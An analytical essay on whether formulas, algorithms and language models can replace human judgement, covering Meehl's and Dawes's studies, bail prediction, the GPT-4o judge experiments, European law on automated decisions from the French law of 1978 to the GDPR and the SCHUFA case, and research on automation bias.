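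For example, an analyst comparing two welfare schemes has to put a value on keeping a family together. If he doesn't know the value, he can invent a figure or leave the matter out, which has the same effect as entering zero. Burck had trusted the people who write a program to notice what it leaves out, but Hoos's case suggests that they will do so only if they know the subject. Someone who has never worked in a welfare office may fill in every blank in the model without realising that any of them were difficult to answer.

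Hoos examined an actual project, so her evidence is stronger than most of what Mowshowitz offered. But it is only one case, and the project failed. It shows how analysts can put poor judgements into a model, but not what would have happened to families if California had used one to run its welfare system.

Mowshowitz relied on analogy to predict the future of social workers. He argued that they held positions like those of junior managers, whose work computers had already made more routine, so the same would happen to social workers. He openly called this "informed speculation", and defended it on the ground that no hard data would be available until it was too late to do much about the change. Waiting for proof can do harm, but social workers differ from junior managers such as stock controllers in ways that might matter, not least because they visit people who can tell them that the computer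 is wrong.

### Writing rules for a bank

The fullest study of incomprehensible programs was Ronni Rosenberg's MIT master's thesis, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980), which Weizenbaum supervised and IBM helped to fund. Rosenberg began by arguing that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who is using it and for what. An airline's reservation program may be clear to the clerk who uses it every day but baffling to the analyst who has to change it.

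Rosenberg was also interested in how people come to rely on a program's output. Checking it is often too expensive. She quoted John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, who thought that, as a matter of simple economics, a well-paid man could not spend a week doing by hand what a computer does in minutes. Rosenberg replied that for vital decisions, such as military ones, people need good reason to trust the output. A company that buys a computer to save labour has little reason to pay for that labour again as a check, so its staff may trust the machine without ever deciding whether it is reliable.

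Her best example was the computer system the Bank of America built in the late 1960s. Its designers soon discovered that no organised set of rules governed the bank's work. Staff handled anything unusual informally, often case by case, and could take a customer's circumstances into account. This had worked well enough that the bank had never needed a formal policy. The computer needed one, so the designers wrote rules, and the new system then discouraged staff from tailoring decisions to individual customers, though nobody had intended it to.

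Of the critics' examples, this one comes closest to documenting the change from judgement to calculation that Weizenbaum described. It also shows that the change can begin before the computer is switched on, when somebody first writes down what the staff are supposed to do. But Rosenberg's account gives no source or figures, and she did not compare how customers were treated before and after. Some may have been better off under the rules, especially those the bank's staff had tended not to favour.

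Much of the rest of her evidence came from other people's books and conversations with computer scientists and others. She reports that most of the computer scientists she spoke to had a favourite example of an incomprehensible system, usually a large operating system, and that many smiled when they talked about it. This is good evidence that the experience was common among programmers. She also says a vice-president of the computer maker Burroughs believed that incomprehensible systems were the industry's most serious problem, but acknowledges in a one-word footnote that this is "Hearsay".

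### Whose judgement did computers replace?

Some researchers did observe firsthand how organisations used their computers. Alan Westin and Michael Baker's *Databanks in a Free Society* (1972) was a large field study, but it focused on record-keeping and privacy, and a bank can keep a customer's file private and still use a formula to turn her down. Rob Kling and Kenneth Laudon studied computing in local government. Kling and his colleague Walt Scacchi, in a definition that Rosenberg repeats, treated computing as a "package" that included the machines and programs, people's skills, the departments that kept everything running, and beliefs about what computers were good for. This makes it harder to attribute a change in an office to the computer, because two town halls may have the same machine as part of quite different packages.

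Mowshowitz summarised research on computers in management, without naming the studies. The most dramatic effects were on middle managers. Some lost their posts, others had their jobs redefined, and on the whole they lost autonomy and responsibility. Senior managers were hardly affected, which Mowshowitz attributed partly to management information systems falling short of their promise and partly to researchers asking the wrong questions.

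Mowshowitz thought that computers took judgement away from some officials and served those already in power, as part of the same change. If a head office writes rules that its branch managers must follow, the managers exercise less judgement, but the head office has exercised a lot of it in choosing the rules. Weizenbaum had written that responsibility for such systems evaporates, but in Mowshowitz's account someone at the top still sets the goals and benefits from them, even if the person at the counter cannot explain them. A critic who accepts this account should worry more about who gets to program the machines than about what the machines will do.

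But Mowshowitz's explanation was too flexible. If a computer strengthened senior managers, he could take this as confirmation, and if it seemed to have no effect on them, he could reply that researchers had not looked beneath the surface. The later research on middle managers was also less consistent than his summary suggests. A better test would have followed similar town halls or companies, some that bought computers and some that did not, and recorded who made which decisions in each.

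### Claims that nobody could test

The critics collected examples of failures and hardly ever counted how many cases had gone well. Often no counts were available. Hart and Goldwater found that even NORAD had kept no records of false messages from its own computers and communications equipment before June 1980, so nobody could say whether the system was becoming safer. NORAD's spokesmen thought that such messages occurred two or three times a year.

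Some claims were impossible to test at the time because they were about the distant future. Weizenbaum feared that people would hand down ever larger programs from one generation to the next, unable either to change them or to do without them. Because people die, each generation has to learn its culture afresh and alters it in the process. He thought that programs might stop this and leave a world in which somebody had settled long ago what counted as a fact. Computers had been in general use for only about twenty years, so it was too early to tell whether he was right. Wiener's warning about machines that learn from war games was also untestable, because a decisive test would have required a nuclear war.

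Other claims could have been tested at the time. Researchers could have planted errors in a program's output to see how often officials noticed them, or asked the people who maintained a program to predict what a small change would do. They could also have given the same cases to a computer and a loan officer and waited to see who repaid. The psychologist Paul Meehl had been comparing experts with formulas in this way since the 1950s, but the critics made little use of his results.

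## Do people decide better than rules and models?

The critics assumed that human judgement adds something worth keeping, and accuracy is the easiest possible benefit to check. Meehl's results were awkward for the critics because they suggested that experts often predict less accurately than a simple formula. In 1954 he reviewed about 20 studies that compared two ways of forecasting what somebody would do or how an illness would turn out. In one, an expert such as a psychiatrist studies the facts and forms an opinion. In the other, which psychologists call mechanical prediction, somebody puts the facts into a fixed formula or table that always gives the same forecast for the same facts. Grove and Meehl (1996) later reported in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the formula had done at least as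 well as the expert in every study in the review.

### From 20 studies to 136

An early comparison dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 offenders whom Illinois had released on parole. Experts judged whether each of 21 facts about an offender, such as age, the nature of the crime and the number of earlier offences, was favourable or unfavourable, and Burgess simply counted how many there were of each. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable fraction of the cases undecided.

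In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted the grades of new college students. They had each student's aptitude score, high-school record and personality tests, an eight-page form about matters such as hobbies and quiet places to study, and an interview. A formula that used only the aptitude score and high-school record predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better. The extra information gave the counsellors no advantage, even though people usually defend interviews by saying they bring out things a form would miss.

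Grove later searched for every such study on health or human behaviour published in English since the 1920s, and found 136. He and his colleagues published the full analysis in 2000, but he and Meehl had already reported the count in 1996. Formulas were clearly more accurate in 64 studies and experts in 8, and there was little difference in the other 64. A difference counted as clear if, for example, the formula was right 60 per cent of the time and the expert 50 per cent. In most of the studies the experts had more information than the formula, and they never had less. Their training and experience made little difference to how well they did against the formula. The eight studies that favoured experts had nothing obvious in common, so Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and to the experts' extra information.

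Nearly half of the studies were therefore close to a tie. Grove and Meehl thought it fair to count ties in favour of the formula, which is usually cheaper. Someone who agrees with Weizenbaum that it matters who decides would count them the other way, because a person could decide those cases with no real loss of accuracy. Grove also excluded some comparisons in which the experts could decline to make a prediction while the formula had to predict for everybody. He was right to, because the experts might have skipped the hardest cases. But it is useful for a doctor or a judge to recognise when the facts don't settle a case, and the results don't measure that ability.

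### Knowing what to add

Four years before Weizenbaum's book came out, the psychologist Robyn Dawes reported that even formulas with random weights could predict better than human judges. He was writing for other researchers in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), but he set out the argument more fully for American psychologists in general in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). There he distinguished proper formulas, for which researchers choose the weights that best fit known outcomes, from improper ones, for which they get the weights some other way, for instance by making them all equal.

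Suppose one applicant to a graduate school has 750 on the entrance test and a grade average of 3.3, and another has 680 and 3.7. Test scores and grades are on different scales, so the formula first measures how far each figure is from the average applicant's, in units of the typical spread. If the averages are 650 and 3.5, and the typical spreads are 100 and 0.2, the scores with equal weights are

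first applicant: (750 − 650)/100 + (3.3 − 3.5)/0.2 = 1.0 − 1.0 = 0

second applicant: (680 − 650)/100 + (3.7 − 3.5)/0.2 = 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3

and the school should prefer the second. The table gives some of the results Dawes collected. Each figure is the correlation between the forecasts and what actually happened, so 0 means that the forecasts were no help and 1 that they were perfect.

| Task | Human judges | Formula imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
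|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling psychosis from neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades, predicted by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, predicted by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Dawes chose the size of each weight at random, but he first made sure that each fact counted in the right direction. When they all do, the exact weights matter surprisingly little. For example, if two unrelated facts, X and Y, have the same spread, then a formula that counts Y twice (X + 2Y) and one that counts X twice (2X + Y) give scores with a correlation of (1 × 2 + 2 × 1)/(1² + 2²) = 0.8.

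People do worse than these crude formulas partly because people are inconsistent. A tired admissions officer may give grades less weight in the afternoon than he did in the morning. A formula that imitates him applies his usual policy to every applicant, and this is often enough to beat him. For the same reason, Clarkson's program, which imitated an investment officer, might in principle have picked better shares than the officer did. People are also bad at combining different kinds of evidence, even when they have noticed the right things. In one study, expert doctors recorded various features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated how severe each case was. The ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features the doctors had recorded did.

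Dawes knew of only one published exception to the rule that a formula imitating an expert does better than the expert. In that study, 43 loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers were correct for 74 per cent of the firms, and formulas imitating them were correct for 72 per cent. Another researcher then rescaled the financial figures and got the opposite result. The simplest formula, the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities, was correct for 80 per cent of the firms, and only nine of the loan officers did better.

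The 0.19 for the Oregon admissions committee comes from only 23 students, and nobody knows how the applicants it rejected would have done. The correlations are also low. Even 0.48 accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the students' ratings, so a school that uses the formula will still be wrong about many people. A dean who saw similar figures told Dawes that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that a little accuracy is better than less, and that people's careers may not be very predictable. This is a good reason to prefer the formula to the committee, but also to avoid letting either decide too much.

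Dawes thought that formulas still needed experts. Somebody has to know that grades matter, or which features of a biopsy to record, and he thought that experts were good at this. The critics were therefore right that human judgement contributes something, but much of that contribution comes before anyone applies the formula. To predict accurately, it was usually enough to think about applicants in general, without judging each one individually.

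### The broken leg

Meehl himself described the most important exception. In his example, a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor's doctor then mentions that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would set the formula aside and predict that he will stay home. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to have shown up in the records.

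The three months in hospital counted in favour of the man in the tenancy case in a similar way, but they are less decisive than a broken leg, since some people who fall ill do go on to miss more payments. The trouble with allowing exceptions is that people make them too often. Suppose a formula is right about 80 applicants in 100, and a reviewer overrides it for 14. In four cases he knows a decisive fact and corrects a mistake. In the other ten he only has a strong feeling, and the formula was right about eight of them. He corrects 4 + 2 = 6 mistakes and makes eight new ones, leaving 78 correct.

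Dawes saw this attitude at a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor, which stopped using a diagnostic formula because it made "obvious errors". He knew of no clinician who did better than the formula overall. A clinician can easily remember a machine's obvious errors but may never learn of his own. Dawes also pointed out that a department that makes an exception for a low-scoring applicant with a special talent must turn away someone with a higher score, whose talents it may never have looked into.

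### Who gets bail

Bail is a good test because the decision depends heavily on a prediction. An American judge deciding whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail has to predict what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used machine learning to make the same prediction. They found that judges were releasing many high-risk defendants while jailing low-risk ones. In their simulation, following the algorithm could have reduced crime by up to about a quarter without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people in jail by up to about two-fifths without increasing crime.

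*The Selective Labels Problem* explains why researchers cannot simply count how often judges and an algorithm are right. Researchers can see whether a defendant returns to court only if a judge released him. If the algorithm would have released someone the judge jailed, nobody knows whether he would have returned, and the judge may have had a good reason for jailing him that isn't in the file.

One way around this problem is to use the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of those released fail to return. A strict judge with similar defendants releases 80 of 100, and 15 fail to return. Researchers can have the algorithm choose the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to keep in jail. If eight of those ten were among the 18 who failed to return, only ten failures remain among the other 80, compared with 15 for the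 strict judge. The researchers know what all 80 did because the lenient judge released them. The method works only if the two judges see similar defendants, and it cannot show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even the lenient judge had jailed. Estimates for the whole system, such as the reductions in crime and jailing, therefore depend partly on assumptions about how people who were never released would have behaved.

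Kleinberg and colleagues also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. The results suggested that the judges were giving weight to things that had little to do with the risk. This fits what Dawes had found in admissions officers and clinicians.

An algorithm that does well in a simulation may not do well in court. COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts have consulted about more than a million defendants. According to *Psychological AI*, it uses more than 130 variables, which the company does not disclose, and predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. That comparison comes from a 2018 test by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid. It doesn't show that judges predict better than COMPAS, since the test compared the program with members of the public. But it removes the usual excuse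 for a secret formula, which is that its complexity makes it more accurate. *Psychological AI* describes an alternative that selects variables, fits their weights and then rounds the weights. Rounding gives up some precision to improve the predictions, and a defendant could check the result by hand.

In many courts the judge sees a program's recommendation and can override it. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges who could do this. Most of them did worse when they overrode the algorithm than if they had followed it, but a small minority did better, apparently because they made good use of information the algorithm lacked. A court that wanted to use this finding would have to identify those judges and also watch for the opposite fault, automation bias, in which people accept whatever the machine recommends.

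These bail programs are older statistical tools, but newer systems are also hard to evaluate. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025), a commentary on Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues' new statistical methods, still treats selective labels as the core problem. Researchers have to judge a proposed system using data collected under the human system it might replace.

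### Sympathy and precedent

Some people object to formulas for reasons other than accuracy. Dawes once overheard a young woman complaining that it was "horribly unfair" for a psychology department to reject her on numbers alone, without an interview. He argued that an interview would not have shown the department what she was like either, and that her grades represented three and a half years of work. He wrote that using a less accurate method to seem humane was "cheating the people we serve". This is a strong reply to people who want interviews because they expect better predictions. But the young woman may have wanted a chance to speak before the department rejected her, which a more accurate formula would not have given her.

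Judges are supposed to do more than predict. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested this part of the job by giving GPT-4o a case that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024 and has since replaced it with much stronger models. The case was a simulated appeal over international war crimes, with four versions that varied whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically or unsympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent.

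The sympathetic portrait influenced the judges, but precedent had little effect. GPT-4o's decisions followed precedent and were unaffected by the portrait, much like those of law students in the earlier experiment. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model respond more like a judge, but none worked. The 31 judges were split among four versions, with fewer than eight per version on average, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of precedent. The judges also knew that no real defendant would go to prison.

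In a later study, judges and a GPT model decided a technical question of jurisdiction under either a firm rule or a looser standard. The model followed the law every time under both. The judges made some errors even under the rule and seemed to make more under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant. Errors are also harder to define under a standard, because people who write one usually mean to leave the judge some discretion.

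Readers disagree about which response to the war crimes case was better. A Washington Post column, excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggested the judges had shown either their fallibility or their "superior wisdom", and that perhaps these were the same thing. In an older version of this disagreement among legal scholars, formalists think a judge should apply the law as it stands, while realists think judges always respond to the facts and people in front of them, often for good reasons. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner argued in the Ryerson Lecture that AI was unlikely to replace human judges soon.

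Weizenbaum would presumably have sided with the realists, since he thought a judge needs to know what it is like to be frightened for somebody. But the experiment varied only how the papers portrayed the defendant. A real defendant may seem sympathetic because he deserves mercy, or because he has an expensive lawyer or reminds the judge of her nephew. Another man who did the same thing may have none of these advantages. The judges' response is evidence that they felt sympathy, but it doesn't show that they felt it for the right people. On an appeal about whether a lower court applied the law correctly, the formalist has the better argument. But at sentencing, where the law often lets a judge consider character and circumstances, ignoring them would be a mistake.

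The model's consistency does not make it neutral either. Some judges and scholars hope that language models can leave less to a judge's subjective choices by supplying empirical evidence of what the words of a law ordinarily mean. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, call this a false promise, and Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, conclude that training on huge amounts of text is not enough to prepare a model for the task. A speaker on a panel reported by Harvard Law School blamed random and arbitrary choices in the models' design. Such choices are harder to dispute than the equal weights in Dawes's formula, because hardly anyone can find the ones that lead a model to one reading of a law over another.

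### What counts as accurate?

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) tried to score language models for accuracy in sentencing. It acknowledged that nobody knows the correct sentence and used the average of the judges' own sentences as its benchmark. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did, and the paper concluded that models with suitable prompts can sentence more accurately than people.

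A model that gives the average of several judges' sentences can be more accurate than the judges typically are. Suppose three judges would give the same man two, four and six years, and the model gives him the average, four. If the right sentence is three years, the judges are wrong by about 1.7 years on average, and the model is wrong by one. Whatever the right sentence is, the average is never further from it than the judges are on average. Defendants with identical cases also should not get two years or six depending on who hears them. But a model that matches the average perfectly would repeat any mistake the judges share. If all three judges are too harsh and the right sentence is one year, the model is wrong by three years, while the judge who gave two years is wrong by only one.

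Parole boards and banks can check their forecasts because they eventually find out who broke parole and who repaid. Sentencing has what Moor called fuzzy standards, and nothing that happens later shows how many years a man deserved. Even for bail decisions, researchers had to choose which outcome to predict before they could judge who predicted it well. They might choose missed court dates, any new arrest or only violent crime. A judge might also care that a defendant will lose her job if she spends a month in jail, and even a perfect forecast of missed court dates would not show how to weigh them against that loss.

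*Judging facts, judging norms* criticises the common assumption that a system built to predict facts is suited to helping people make judgements of this kind. Its example is courts that use predictions of reoffending to decide bail, sentencing and probation. A model can also give different verdicts depending on whether the people who labelled its training examples were recording facts or judging whether someone had broken a rule.

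The two kinds of question can sometimes be separated. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to change to a hollow-point bullet, which they said would better stop a person from firing back. Civil liberties and minority groups objected that it caused worse injuries, and each side found ballistics experts to support it. Dawes describes how two researchers, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, asked what mattered in a bullet of the policymakers, who named stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. The researchers asked the experts only to rate each bullet on these points. The policymakers could not agree on how much each point should count, so the researchers weighted them equally. This led to a bullet that had more stopping power than the old one and was less likely to cause serious injury, and the city council accepted it.

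Experts rated most bullets worse than some other bullet on both stopping power and harm, so those could be ruled out no matter how anyone weighed the two. Choosing among the remaining eight meant deciding how much harm to accept for more stopping power. Giving equal weight to stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders did not avoid that decision. The ratings for injury and danger to bystanders were almost identical, so harm counted about twice as much as stopping power. Perhaps harm should count that much, but testing the bullets could not have settled whether it should.

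## Does requiring a person to take part bring judgement back?

Tests cannot settle how much a hospital stay should count against a borrower, just as they could not settle which bullet Denver should choose. An obvious remedy is to require a person to take part in such decisions. France passed a law requiring this in January 1978, about two years after Weizenbaum's book came out, and the European Union later extended the rule to every member state. Lawmakers have kept rewriting the rule, largely because it is hard to specify how much the person has to do.

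### The French rule of 1978

The French law followed a scandal over SAFARI, a government database. A news report revealed that the government wanted to combine everything it held on each citizen under a single identifier, and the argument that followed led to a law to protect citizens from the new powers of computers. Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, points out that a rule about automated decisions could not be taken for granted, since the early German data protection laws had none.

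The government's draft of August 1976 barred courts and public authorities from basing a decision solely on automated processing if the decision involved assessing somebody's behaviour. The text that parliament adopted, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), differs in three ways. It adds private decisions, including those made by banks and landlords. It omits the word *seul* ("only") from the sentence about courts, so a judge may not base a decision on such processing even when there are other grounds. It also narrows the rule to processing that defines a person's "profile or personality".

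A French judge would therefore have found it very hard to use a program like COMPAS. A French bank could use a credit score as long as it was not the only basis for the decision, but the law did not specify how much else the bank had to consider.

The senators who examined the bill were thinking mostly about the future. According to Djeffal, their 1977 report mentions "crime coefficients" in the United States, apparently a forerunner of the predictions that American courts now consult. The senators feared that decisions would lose their "humane character" and that there would be a general "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", especially where somebody had to interpret the law. Meehl's studies do not refute them, because their report had already conceded that human decisions may be "fallible". They wanted somebody to answer for the decision, as Wiener had when he described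 officials hiding behind a device that seems objective.

Some less famous articles of the same law might have done more for the man who could not rent a flat. Article 3 gives everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing when someone uses the results against them. Article 36 lets a person require the holder of an incomplete file to complete it, and the holder usually has the burden of proof in a dispute. If the holder has passed the information to someone else, Article 38 normally requires the holder to tell that recipient about the correction.

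In principle, the furniture shop could have passed a note about the hospital to the credit bureau. The shop might have replied that its record was complete because every field was filled in. But these articles do apply at the point where the information went missing, whereas a person brought in at the letting agency sees only the score.

### More decisions and more exceptions

The European Commission took up the French idea in 1990, when it proposed a data protection law for the whole Community. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) quotes the two reasons it gave. The first, from 1990, was that powerful institutions were building extensive profiles of people, and a person would lose any capacity to influence an institution's decision if it was based on his "data shadow" alone. The second, added in 1992, was that a computer's result looks objective, so a human decision-maker "may attach too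 much weight" to it, "thus abdicating his own responsibilities". Johnson and Kobler had used almost the same word as "abdicating" nearly thirty years earlier.

The two fears need different remedies. A person whom the institution has shut out needs somebody to listen to him, and a clerk who never hears from him doesn't help. The second fear is that an official who is already there will defer to the machine. Merely requiring somebody to be present can't prevent that, because the official in the Commission's own example would meet the requirement.

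The wording changed considerably between the French draft and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's current data protection law.

| Text | Decisions it restricts | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| French draft, 1976 | Court and administrative decisions that assess behaviour and rest only on automated processing | None |
| French law, 1978 | Court decisions that rest on an automated profile; administrative and private decisions that rest only on one | None |
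| Commission proposal, 1990 | Administrative and private decisions that assess conduct and rest only on an automated profile | None |
| Commission's amended proposal, 1992 | Administrative and private decisions that harm the person and rest only on an automated profile | Contracts, and laws with safeguards |
| Directive, 1995 | Decisions with legal or significant effects that rest only on automated evaluation of a person | Contracts, and laws with safeguards |
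| GDPR, 2016 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rest only on automated processing | Contracts, laws with safeguards, and explicit consent |

The exception for contracts in Article 15 of the 1995 directive matters most for the woman who asked her bank for a loan. It turned the French ban into something closer to a right to speak. A computer could refuse her the loan if the bank had suitable safeguards, such as a chance for her to give her point of view. If the computer gave her what she had asked for, the bank needed no such safeguard.

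Bygrave found a case in which even that would fail. A woman asks a bank's automatic service how much she could borrow and gets an offer she is happy with. The program has ignored details of her life that would have qualified her for a larger loan on better terms. She sees no reason to complain, and because the bank has met her request, the case may fall outside the rule altogether.

### How much is enough?

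Read literally, the word "solely" would make the rule useless, because people write the programs and so no decision is ever wholly automatic. Bygrave proposed a looser reading, in which a decision is solely automated if nobody actively exercises any real influence on its outcome, even if it formally goes out under somebody's name. On this reading, the clerk who signs the bank's letter counts as taking part only if he assesses the result before he signs.

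This is a sensible test, but it depends on whether the clerk thought about the file. A bank can prove that the clerk opened it, but it is much harder for the applicant to prove that the clerk didn't think about it.

The European Parliament recognised this problem in 2014, when it proposed that profiling with serious effects should not rest "solely or predominantly" on automated processing and should include a human assessment with an explanation. The word "predominantly" would have prevented a bank from escaping the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer decided. The EU's institutions dropped the word during their negotiations.

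*The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, a chapter comparing the two laws, argues that the GDPR's Article 22 appears stronger than Article 15, but raises doubts about it.

Even a successful objection achieved little under the directive. As Bygrave read it, the bank had to critically review the criteria behind the decision, but it didn't have to change them or add others. On this reading, a bank that reconsidered its points for missed payments and kept them would have met its obligation.

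Another part of the directive, potentially more powerful, gave people a right to know the logic of such decisions. Bygrave inferred that the decision-makers must therefore understand that logic themselves and document it. An institution that met these requirements could not use the incomprehensible programs Weizenbaum described to judge people.

Bygrave also thought that being judged by a machine might sometimes be a significant effect in itself, because it could insult a person's dignity. This resembles Weizenbaum's moral objection but relies less on one man's conscience, since how much the insult mattered would depend on whether a considerable number of other people thought it reasonable to feel insulted.

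### The credit score that was a decision

The rule is also harder to apply when several firms share a decision, because each can say that another made it. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the German company that produced the score. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the case was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

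A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but would not say which facts it had used or how much each one counted, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more, so she went to court, and the German court asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was already an automated decision.

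Article 22 applies only if three conditions hold, and the Court took them in turn.

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, but it covers acts that significantly affect somebody as well as acts with legal effects. The Court held that this was broad enough to include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the question before the Court described it as automated.
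3. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. The German court had found that when a consumer asked a bank for a loan, an insufficient score led to a refusal in almost all cases. That was enough.

The Court concluded that where a score plays a determining role in whether somebody gets credit, producing the score is itself the decision.

The court then explained the problem with the narrower reading, in which the score is only preparation and the bank alone decides. The woman could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. She could demand one from the bank, but the bank generally wouldn't have the information. Both firms could answer truthfully and she would still learn nothing, as happened to the man who complained about his tenancy.

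The Court also settled an argument among commentators by holding that Article 22 is in principle a prohibition, rather than a right that people have to invoke. This matters in practice because, as Djeffal had pointed out, firms may be tempted to break a rule that binds them only when somebody complains.

After SCHUFA, a company can still legally produce credit scores if one of the exceptions applies, and a national law can authorise them if it contains suitable safeguards. The German court doubted whether Germany's law qualified, because the law regulated the use of scores but not their production.

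The ruling also makes a scoring company's duties depend on what its customers do. If one bank refuses 98 of every 100 people with low scores, and another refuses 70 after looking into their circumstances, the same score looks like a decision at the first bank and like advice at the second. This is awkward for the company, but it follows from asking what actually determines the outcome, and having a clerk sign the first bank's letters doesn't change that.

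If the letting agency's score came under this ruling, the man could ask the scoring company to explain its logic, and the company would need a legal basis for scoring him. If that basis was a contract or his consent, he could also ask for a person to intervene and tell that person about the hospital. These rights would help him, but the person at the scoring company starts with the same file as the program and wouldn't know about the hospital unless the man got as far as telling them. The Court also had no reason to consider a firm in the shop's position. A bare record of a missed payment is probably not an evaluation of a person, so the step that lost the explanation may not count as a decision.

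### Other ways to write the rule

Djeffal found several variations outside the EU. Morocco and Senegal follow the French distinction and prohibit courts from basing decisions on automated systems, including those that only support a judge. Uruguay requires an organisation to disclose the criteria it used to assess a person. The Council of Europe's revised data protection convention restricts solely automated decisions that an organisation makes without considering the person's views. This restriction addresses the Commission's first fear, that institutions would decide about people without hearing from them.

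Britain has relaxed its rules through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets organisations automate most significant decisions if they tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention. The Act keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. It defines a decision as solely automated if no person had any "meaningful" involvement, which matches Bygrave's reading and leaves the same question open.

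The EU has meanwhile added a second kind of rule, on human oversight. Djeffal reports that the Commission's 2020 plans for regulating artificial intelligence included this among their requirements and covered systems that only help people to decide. The AI Act that followed requires makers of high-risk systems, including many that score borrowers or sort job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them. The overseers should be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. They should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. These duties have not yet taken effect.

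Telling people to be aware of a bias is a weak remedy if awareness does not remove it. Whether oversight brings judgement back depends partly on how people behave when they work alongside a machine, which psychologists began studying long before the AI Act.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

The classic statement of the problem is the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article "Ironies of Automation". In the industrial plants and aircraft she wrote about, designers automated work because they thought operators were unreliable. But they left operators to do the tasks that designers did not know how to automate, and to take over when the machine failed. These are often the hardest parts of the job, and operators are likely to be out of practice because the machine normally does the work.

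Monitoring is also difficult because even highly motivated people cannot concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where hardly anything happens. And if an organisation bought the computer because it decides faster or considers more factors than a person can, nobody can properly check its decisions as it makes them. Wiener and Samuel had encountered this problem with the checkers program. Bainbridge argued that designers deliberately create this monitoring job and then blame the operator for doing it badly.

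Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested the effect in an experiment published in 1999. They gave students a simulated flight task that involved watching gauges and responding to certain events. Some of the students also had a computer that monitored the task for these events and recommended what to do. The computer was very reliable, but not perfect. The gauges were always right, and all the students could see them.

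The students without the computer did better at monitoring. Those who had it tended to miss events it didn't report, and they often followed its advice when the gauges and their own training contradicted it. They were students, not pilots, and no lives were at stake, so the effect may differ in size in a cockpit. But in one respect their task was easier than that of the clerk at the letting agency. They could see that the computer was wrong by looking at a gauge, whereas the clerk has nothing on the desk about the hospital.

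In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people online to predict how risky various defendants were, with or without the help of a risk assessment. Those who saw the assessment's prediction still did worse than the assessment would have done alone, and they were poor at judging both its accuracy and their own. They also responded to it differently depending on the defendant's race, in ways that tended to raise their estimates of risk for black defendants. A court that added such people to correct the assessment's prejudices could therefore make its decisions more prejudiced. However, the participants were not judges, and they had only a short description of each defendant.

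A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that, on average, a person and an AI system working together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, while there were gains in tasks that involved creating something. The combination tended to outperform both the person and the system when the person was better alone, but adding a person tended to make results worse when the system was better alone.

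This weakens the simplest defence of oversight, that a person and a machine together do better than either alone. The comparison is demanding, though, since the combinations still beat people working alone. The experiments also scored performance on tasks that had some measure of success. They couldn't show whether a person had added mercy, because mercy would have counted as a mistake in most of them.

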